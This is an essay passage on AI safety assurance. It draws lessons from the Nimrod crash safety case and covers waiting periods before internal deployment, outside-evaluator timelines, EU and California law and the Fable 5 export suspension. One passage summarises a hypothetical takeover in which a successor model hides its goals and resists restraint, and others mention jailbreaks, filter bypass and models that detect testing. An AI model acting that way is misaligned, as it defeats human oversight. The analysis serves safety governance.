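The later checks relied on the earlier ones, so together they gave less protection than they appeared to. The project team trusted BAE, and QinetiQ approved what the other two seemed to accept. If three reviewers each had an even chance of noticing the open hazards and worked independently, all three would miss them one time in eight. If the second and third simply trusted the first, all three would miss them half the time.

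QinetiQ, which advised the project team, was independent of BAE and was supposed to check its work, but it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and failed to ask intelligent questions. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one QinetiQ manager either signed off BAE's reports or approved the sign-off without reading them. Independent review is of little use unless someone checks that the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

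The ministry was also under financial pressure. Its logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and repeated reorganisation distracted staff from safety. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands.

Similar faults had appeared on the railways. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash began publishing its findings in 2001. Haddon-Cave recalls that one witness complained to the inquiry that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

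### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced many of these failures to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe seem to have had little reason to read a long report or argue about an open hazard. The safety case became a box-ticking exercise to document that belief.

This belief affects what engineers look for. An engineer who notices fuel couplings near a hot duct and wants evidence that the arrangement is safe will probably accept thirty years of flying. If she instead asks how fuel could reach the duct and what would put out the fire, she will soon discover that the bay has no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave criticises military safety cases for taking the first approach, because they were written to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined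 why its hazards might make it unsafe.

He gives a similar warning about the diagrams engineers use to set out safety cases. Because these diagrams start from the claim that the system is safe, a team can easily fill in whatever supports it. He cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who adds that large, colourful diagrams can make their makers and readers overconfident. Kelly thinks a safety case needs someone skilled at building the argument and someone else skilled at challenging it, and that the second person is too often missing.

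The Nimrod's long service was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If we count each of the 30 years as one trial in which the fleet lost no aircraft to such a fire, then by the rule of three the record is still compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10%. Even that calculation assumes the risk stayed constant, but the Nimrod got its permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF used the ageing aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s. The early years of the record therefore came from an aircraft with a different design and lighter use, much as tests of an old checkpoint may be weak evidence about the model a company releases.

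The record was not clean either. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people got used to them. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes that the Review found in the losses of both the Nimrod and NASA's space shuttle Columbia. In both organisations, past success made people less likely to worry about warning signs.

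Haddon-Cave's diagnosis is a judgement based on documents and testimony, because we can't rerun the project with more sceptical staff. Cost cuts and rushed work might have ruined the safety case even if everyone had been worried about the aircraft. But these pressures don't fully explain why staff at three organisations with different duties all accepted it. A shared belief that the work hardly mattered explains this much better.

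### How the three standards apply

Most of the project team would probably meet the good-faith standard of honest belief, because BAE had given them a false sense of security. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the fundamental problems lay in structure, culture and procedure, and that the people involved were not indifferent.

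BAE is a harder case because its staff could sincerely have thought that the Nimrod was safe while knowing that they had not finished analysing its hazards. If Haddon-Cave is right about the deliberate non-disclosure, those responsible did not honestly believe that the work was complete. A good-faith standard must therefore specify whether developers have to believe that the system is safe, that the testing is complete, or both. If believing that the system is safe is enough, a developer can knowingly skip tests and still meet the standard.

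Even a carefully worded good-faith standard would have been too lenient on the project team and QinetiQ. An adviser who hasn't read a report can honestly believe it contains no problems, so the standard favours that adviser over a more careful one who reads it and finds open hazards. It also excuses people for being confident, although confidence was one reason nobody checked in this case.

The reasonableness standard gives a better result, because a competent manager would have read BAE's reports before accepting them and asked why so many hazards were unresolved. Haddon-Cave used a similar standard. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes him explaining that he measured people against what might reasonably have been expected of them, given their rank, role and responsibilities.

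The claim also fails the objective-evidence standard, since anyone could have counted the open entries without knowing aircraft engineering. But counting would have exposed the problem only until the project team reclassified H73. After that, a reviewer would have had to ask what evidence supported the "Tolerable" classification.

### Objections to the Review

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for "a number of failings" in how it applied its internal procedures. It said it had already applied the lessons, which a military board of inquiry had first identified in 2007. Haddon-Cave had made the much more serious charge that the company deliberately withheld information from its customer.

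In evidence to the inquest, before the Review appeared, Baber said that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if the team had known then what it knew later. He also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe, according to Army Technology. Hindsight would be a stronger defence if the danger had been hard to foresee, but the safety case was meant to find dangerous design flaws, and H73 was already on the list.

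Others have defended the officers. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaign website, claims that those named had no right of reply and that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of failures going back to the mid-1980s. A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, blames a policy that the RAF's supply organisation developed in 1987. If this is correct, Haddon-Cave may have blamed some people for problems they inherited. Fairness matters here because the ministry moved two RAF officers to posts without safety duties after the Review. But even if the problems began earlier, it was no more reasonable to accept a safety case with its most important hazard unresolved.

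### Shorter cases that look for danger

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft would have a single case for its whole service life, backed by one risk register. The armed forces or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

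The emphasis on brevity makes sense, because consultants had sometimes padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones. But a short case can also leave out hazard H73. Writing the case in-house brings in people who know the aircraft, but a regulator that writes a case will find it harder to judge it impartially, so someone else would still need to look for faults.

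He proposes defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. "Confirmation" is an odd word to choose, because the people involved in the disaster had looked mainly for confirmation. He cites clearer advice from Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, who say that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where they are not.

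The government adopted some of his ideas. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records plans for a military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry manages airworthiness. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, so the new name did not last. His criticisms had more influence. The military authority's manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example of common pitfalls, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the Review's criticisms in guidance for its inspectors.

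AI developers could adopt a rule from this case without adopting the whole military system. They would not sign off until every potentially catastrophic hazard was closed, and they would record the evidence that justified closing each one. Recording the evidence is essential, because the Nimrod team could have met the first requirement by calling H73 tolerable.

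## Fixed waiting periods before a model may be used

Engineers worked on the Nimrod safety case for four years without finishing the hazard analysis. AI developers more often have too little time, because a rival is about to release something or a launch date is close. The simplest remedy is a fixed waiting period. Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026, along with a different kind of delay.

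Anthropic will not use a model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make later models more capable until 14 days after training it, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Unlike the 14-day wait, this delay has no fixed end and lasts until Anthropic judges that it is ready.

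### Who decides when the wait is over

Dario Amodei explained both decisions in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a federal law. According to the passage translated in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the law would include a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend considerably.

| Delay | What has to wait | What ends it | Who can lengthen it |
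|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Using a new model in research on the abilities of later models | The date | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for models with significantly greater abilities | The date, unless the agency extends it | A government agency |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Pre-training of the next model | Anthropic's own judgement, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |

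Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but does not define satisfactory progress. It also reports that Anthropic has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though that number doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain.

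The delay is also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders have little way of checking any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. It also says that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus for a stock market listing. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so the commentary accepts that Anthropic did move something. That seems right, but the prospectus can't show whether Anthropic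 will be ready when the delay ends.

Ending a delay by judgement has one clear advantage. If Anthropic's engineers discover in early January that the weights are still easy to steal, the company can keep waiting, whereas a 14-day period would run out regardless. Such judgement can work even under pressure. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release anyway. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

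Amodei called that decision "painful". A fixed minimum would have spared him from making it, and would also have bound a chief executive less willing to wait. But testing can finish well before a fixed period ends. If six days were enough to answer the question about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 60-day rule would have added 54 days in which the developer learned nothing more about that danger.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

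Anthropic's 14 days are meant more to slow AI development than to allow time for testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei worries especially about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. A wait between finishing a model and using it to develop its successor slows that cycle.

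A fixed waiting period slows the development cycle most when progress is fastest, which is when safety researchers most need the time. Suppose a developer needs 70 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 84 days, or by 20%. If better AI researchers later cut the 70 days to 14, the same wait doubles the length of the cycle. However fast the research becomes, the developer can complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

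In practice, the effect would be smaller than these figures because the developer can keep using the previous model during the wait and prepare experiments for the new one to begin on day 15. The wait limits how soon each improvement can contribute to the next, but it does not stop research.

Anthropic's own period is at most a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose. A reasonable explanation for this apparent inconsistency is that a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose much of its lead, while a law would hold back all its American competitors equally. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic has so far said only that it may lengthen its own period, and the explanation would be more convincing if it said when it expects to do so.

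Some critics object to any rule that only slows development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei argues in the essay that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

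thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. The 14-day rule has the same gap. As Reuters describes it, Anthropic will not apply the model to such research for the first 14 days, and the description includes no result that would keep the model out of research on the fifteenth. A wait can give testers the time to find a danger, but the developer also needs a rule about what happens if they do.

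### How Wang's proposal would work

Anna Wang, who writes as annawang, published a more detailed design in November 2026. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* proposes running tests during the waiting period and involving an outsider from the first day.

The developer first files a hash of the checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any number in the model changes the code, and nobody can rebuild the model from the code. The developer can therefore prove which version existed on the filing date without handing it over. The filing date fixes the start of the wait, whereas under Anthropic's rule the start depends on when the company considers training finished. The hash also prevents the developer from testing one version and then using another.

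Retraining a model to fix a fault gives it a new fingerprint, so the rules must say whether the waiting period starts again. Suppose testers find a fault on day 10. If the count restarts after the repair, the developer loses ten days and may prefer to leave a minor fault alone. If the count continues, a developer could file an early version, keep training it for weeks and use a much more capable model on the last day. The auditor might let the count continue for small repairs, provided that testers repeat the most important tests on the new version.

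A fixed waiting period requires a minimum number of days to pass before a model may be used. Wang does not specify the number, which her title gives as X. A rule could also require a list of tests to be completed.

The rule must also say which uses it blocks. Blocking every internal use would prevent the safety tests, so the rule needs exemptions. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides what counts. Some work is hard to classify. Researchers who use a new model to improve how well other models follow instructions are doing alignment work, but they may also be making those models better at research. The developer could give the auditor a list of exempt projects before the wait begins, so that nobody can relabel a project halfway through.

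A waiting-period rule also has to define which models it covers. If every minor update had to wait, developers would spend much of the year waiting to use small corrections. But if the rule covers only large improvements, a developer can avoid the wait by splitting one into smaller updates, such as five that each add two points to a test score instead of one that adds ten. One solution is to compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, instead of with the version just before it.

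The emergency exception, for a new model that could counter one already doing harm, is sensible but easy to abuse. If the developer alone can declare an emergency, it may treat a commercial deadline as one. It would be better for the auditor, who already holds the fingerprint, to grant the exception and record the reason.

Even with these details settled, a fingerprint shows only that a version existed on a certain date, not that nobody used the model early. To rule out early use, the auditor would need the records of what ran on the company's computers, or colleagues inside the company who can see them. A fixed waiting period is easier to verify than a judgement about safety, but an outsider can't verify it from the dates alone.

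### How long outside evaluators have had

The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI describes a wait of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods and most of the large-scale risks it covers. Outside evaluators have rarely had that long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed in developers' system cards and evaluators' reports.

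| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
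| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures come from a list that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked, although most entries quote the original document. The list omits evaluations whose length nobody disclosed. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch also has less than a week to work, since they must finish early enough for the developer to read the results.

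GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose evaluator had access for the full European period. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, so OpenAI had about a week to act on them before launch.

Testing periods can shrink quickly, as OpenAI's did between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Its red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before the launch in May 2024. Four months later, METR had six days to test o1-preview. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures cover whole programmes and the last covers a single evaluator. METR later had three weeks to test GPT-5, but SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

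Anthropic's 14-day wait contains ten business days, which is longer than most of the periods in the table but half the European minimum. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would contain roughly 43 to 64 business days, two to three times that minimum. A wait only helps outside evaluators if they get access when it starts. Otherwise, a developer could spend the first ten days of a 14-day period on its own tests and leave an outside group with the last four.

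The right number of days also depends on whether the tests already exist. AISI could run its sabotage scenarios on Opus 4.6 in three working days because it had tested earlier models in a similar way. Apollo would first have had to develop new experiments for the same model. A fixed period suits running familiar tests much better than investigating a problem that testers discover during the period.

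### What can go wrong during the wait

The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that it prevents managers from deciding to stop testing early. When early results look good and a launch date is near, a manager can always find a reason to finish on day 9, but a 14-day rule applies whatever the reason. The rule would protect testers best if it were law, because Anthropic describes its own version as an experiment and can end it.

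But the waiting period runs even when nobody is testing. Testers may spend a week waiting for computing power, or discover that their access to the model doesn't work. A simple correction would be to count only the days on which testers have working access. SecureBio's lost day would then have extended the wait instead of shortening the test. This would make the rule a little harder to check, since someone must record when access failed.

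Some faults also take longer to appear. Suppose that in ordinary use a model causes a certain serious error once every 30 days on average, at random times. Observers who watch one copy of the model for 14 days have a 37% chance of seeing the error at least once. The chance rises to 86% after 60 days and 95% after 90. The 95% figure is another example of the rule of three, because 90 days is three times the average gap. With a 14-day wait, the observers would probably see nothing and might conclude that the error doesn't happen.

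Running more copies can replace some of this time. Observing ten copies for 14 days gives 140 days of experience and raises the chance of seeing the error to 99%. This works for errors that occur at random, but not for those that need time to develop. A model that works on one project for two months may drift from its instructions, and attackers may need weeks to share and refine a method. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only once a system operates in complex real situations. No waiting period before use can reveal those, so developers also need to monitor the model afterwards.

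### Delaying release while using the model inside the company

A waiting period that applies only to public release still lets a company use the model internally, which can be more dangerous. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI takeover. A company first uses a model internally to do AI research and help build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which seizes control if it is both able and inclined to. Although the takeover happens after the release, the first model shaped the successor's goals while it was used internally. Testing the successor before its release may come too late to intervene, because a model that capable could hide its goals or resist attempts to restrain it.

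The post also argues that delaying a release has drawbacks, because fewer outside researchers can study the model, the public has less time to adapt, and a small group has sole use of a powerful tool. Its main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The post tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

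This argument is persuasive about models that might pursue their own goals, but much less so about misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can't use a model that only Anthropic's staff can reach. The post accepts that a delay probably reduces such dangers in the short term, but questions whether the benefit lasts. It also concedes that public release speeds up the race by letting rival companies use the model for their own AI research. Whether to delay release should therefore depend on which danger the tests have left unresolved. Delaying release helps if that danger is weapons, even if internal work continues, but if it is the model's goals, the developer should hold back internal research first.

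Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts internal research, which makes it better aimed than a delay in release alone. But research on later models is only one internal use. A model could also damage the company's systems while writing code for its products or doing safety work, which the rule exempts. METR recommended in January 2025 that companies test for dangerous abilities before any widespread internal use. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by postponing the full internal deployment of one model, as The Straits Times reports, but that decision was separate from the rule.

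A wait after training also does nothing about theft. METR points out that companies can stop using a model or withdraw it from customers, but thieves can steal a trained model's weights even if nobody is using it. To guard against theft, a company has to delay training until its security is good enough, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six-week delay.

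## Honest belief, reasonable belief and evidence in AI law

Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait a set number of days. The AI laws already in force in Europe and California mostly let developers decide when testing is finished, but differ in what a developer must be able to show to justify that decision.

### European rules on acceptable risk

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", run adversarial tests, document the testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The standard rises as testing methods improve. A test that was good enough in 2025 may be too weak for a newer model that can detect that it is being tested, even if the developer sincerely trusts the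 result.

Article 55 doesn't specify how low the risk must be. Developers can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories largely decide for themselves how much risk to accept, usually by defining measurable tiers of dangerous ability. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin.

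OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the Code, has three tiers for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach the third is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

The safety margin accounts for weak testing and for later improvements in how people use the model. Suppose a developer decides that danger begins when a model completes half of a set of hacking exercises. If better tools usually raise scores by ten percentage points in the months after release, a model that scores 45% is too close to the limit. The Code requires an appropriate margin but gives no number, so another developer could choose two percentage points and try to justify that.

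The Code is stricter about the tests themselves. Their results should be valid, reproducible and relevant to real use, and testers should draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. The tests on the practice network, where a software fault blocked 120 of 200 attacks, would fail this requirement even if the test lead honestly believed her summary.

After sign-off, a signatory must still update its assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses in its own systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

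The European rules set something close to an objective-evidence standard for the tests. The standard for the final decision is nearer to reasonableness, because the developer chooses how much risk to accept. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's report and can question that choice.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

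These developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). About every three months, they must send a state agency any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The law sets no minimum amount of testing, so a company that published an undemanding framework, followed it and reported the results truthfully would apparently comply. But the law bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. ZwillGen notes that, for large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks.

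An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A developer who has made a false statement must meet both conditions for the exception to apply. The table applies them to a test lead who reports that her company's testing is complete and has found no serious danger.

| What happened | Is the report false? | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Result |
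|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden software fault spoiled most of the runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | The exception applies |
| An engineer warned her about the fault, and she sincerely thought it trivial | Yes | Yes | No | The exception does not apply |
| The results were ambiguous, and she privately believed the model was dangerous | Yes | No | Yes | The exception does not apply |
| She thought the testing was unfinished, but it was complete and had found nothing | No | No | Yes | The ban does not apply |

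Without the reasonableness condition, the law would excuse a developer who never looked at the results, just as QinetiQ never read BAE's reports on the Nimrod. The good-faith condition bars a developer from publishing the most comforting interpretation of ambiguous results while believing something else. Ambiguous results are common in AI testing, so the good-faith condition is likely to matter more than it first appears.

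The exception is harder to apply to a company than to one person. If an engineer knew about the fault but the person who wrote the published report did not, a court would have to decide whose belief counts. Courts have already interpreted similar wording in disputes over contracts and share offerings.

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that companies will avoid the risk of a false statement by saying as little as possible. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Large developers must publish their assessments, but they can word them vaguely. "We tested the model extensively" is much harder to prove false than "we ran 200 valid attacks". The maximum penalty, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, may also be too low to deter a company racing its competitors.

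An outside audit could make vague claims harder to sustain, and Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit duty. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would approve a weak framework that the company followed faithfully. To judge whether the testing was sufficient, the auditor would also need to examine the raw results and assess whether the tests could have found the danger. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to defend a decision under it.

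### What driverless cars need in California

California demands much more from a company that wants to deploy driverless cars. The manufacturer starts by certifying its own belief. Section 228.08 of the *Order to Adopt*, the deployment rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires it to certify that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied, based on the results of the tests and validations", that they are safe for public roads.

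Alone, this requirement would be close to a good-faith standard, although a manufacturer that had ignored its test results could not truthfully sign. But section 228.10 also requires the testing to "satisfy the department" that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. So both the manufacturer and a regulator with no commercial interest in the cars must be confident in the system.

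Revisions adopted in April 2026 give the department more evidence. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy driverless cars commercially. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage.

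Manufacturers must also submit a safety case that covers, among other things, cybersecurity, the safety of the AI and how the company will operate the vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) compares this with the voluntary self-assessments that the federal road safety agency encourages. Manufacturers tended to fill those assessments with general descriptions of their products, and the agency neither approves nor comments on what they submit. California's department will judge the substance of a safety case and may call in outside experts. It will also see the previous year's records of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck.

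The mileage minimum would be weak evidence by itself. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a serious crash are compatible with a rate of about one such crash every 33,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove a million miles a year would have about 30. The minimum is more useful for ensuring that the company has some experience on the roads where it plans to operate, which the department can examine alongside the safety case.

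The rules also require a manufacturer to update its safety case if, after approval, it wants to add a new type of road or a new area, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, it must also drive another 25,000 test miles. It can't use the change until the department approves it. AI developers face a similar problem when they give a tested model new tools, and a list of changes that automatically require new tests would probably help them too.

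The department still has a lot of discretion. Covington notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a manufacturer can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough. The rules may also change, since some provisions have yet to take effect and the Teamsters union has promised legal action. Even so, the rules combine a minimum amount of testing with a reasoned argument and a decision-maker outside the company, whereas SB 53 only requires AI developers to make disclosures, and to do so honestly and with reasonable care.

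### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

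Anthropic had made a limited claim about Fable's safety. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and eventually a universal one. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. On that basis, it judged Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

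The government gave different reasons in writing and in conversation. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, and that officials had told it verbally about a possible jailbreak.

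According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

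If those tests are accurate, the Amazon report did not refute Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks, and this one gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended. In its first statement, the company described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts gave Anthropic some independent support in an open letter.

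If a safety standard lets developers release any model that adds little to what rival models can already do, nobody has to ask whether the existing models are already too dangerous. A series of small increases in capability could also add up to a large one.

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something. It did not rest on any AI safety law. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that, "until further notice", Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them.

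Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had this power. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But export rules on technology usually apply when someone hands over the technology itself, such as source code. A person who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

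The department might reply that a rival with enough of those answers can train its own model on them. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules already exclude compiled ordinary software from this kind of control, even though people can also reverse-engineer it with effort. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way.

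The process also had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had clashed before with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but a public explanation would have made retaliation easier to rule out.

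#### How the suspension ended

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that talks had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models after evaluating the risks they "now" presented, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

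In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

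A filter that blocks 99% of attacks may still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts with the same technique are probably not independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government didn't publish the result it was looking for, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter, the promises or the negotiations settled the matter. If CAISI did consider even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the new filter can't fully explain the change.

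The government's approval of Fable didn't protect Anthropic from any of this. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. But the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary mechanism for government and industry to work together on releases (Mayer Brown, 2026). An informal approval under such an arrangement doesn't bind another official who sees new evidence or weighs the old evidence differently. In a post quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick later said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the company hadn't needed formal approval to release the model.

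The exception in SB 53 would not have helped either. It can protect a developer from a penalty for an honest and reasonable mistake, but it doesn't entitle the developer to keep a dangerous model on the market. This is sensible because the government should be able to act quickly if outsiders discover a serious danger, even if the developer tested carefully and nobody is to blame.

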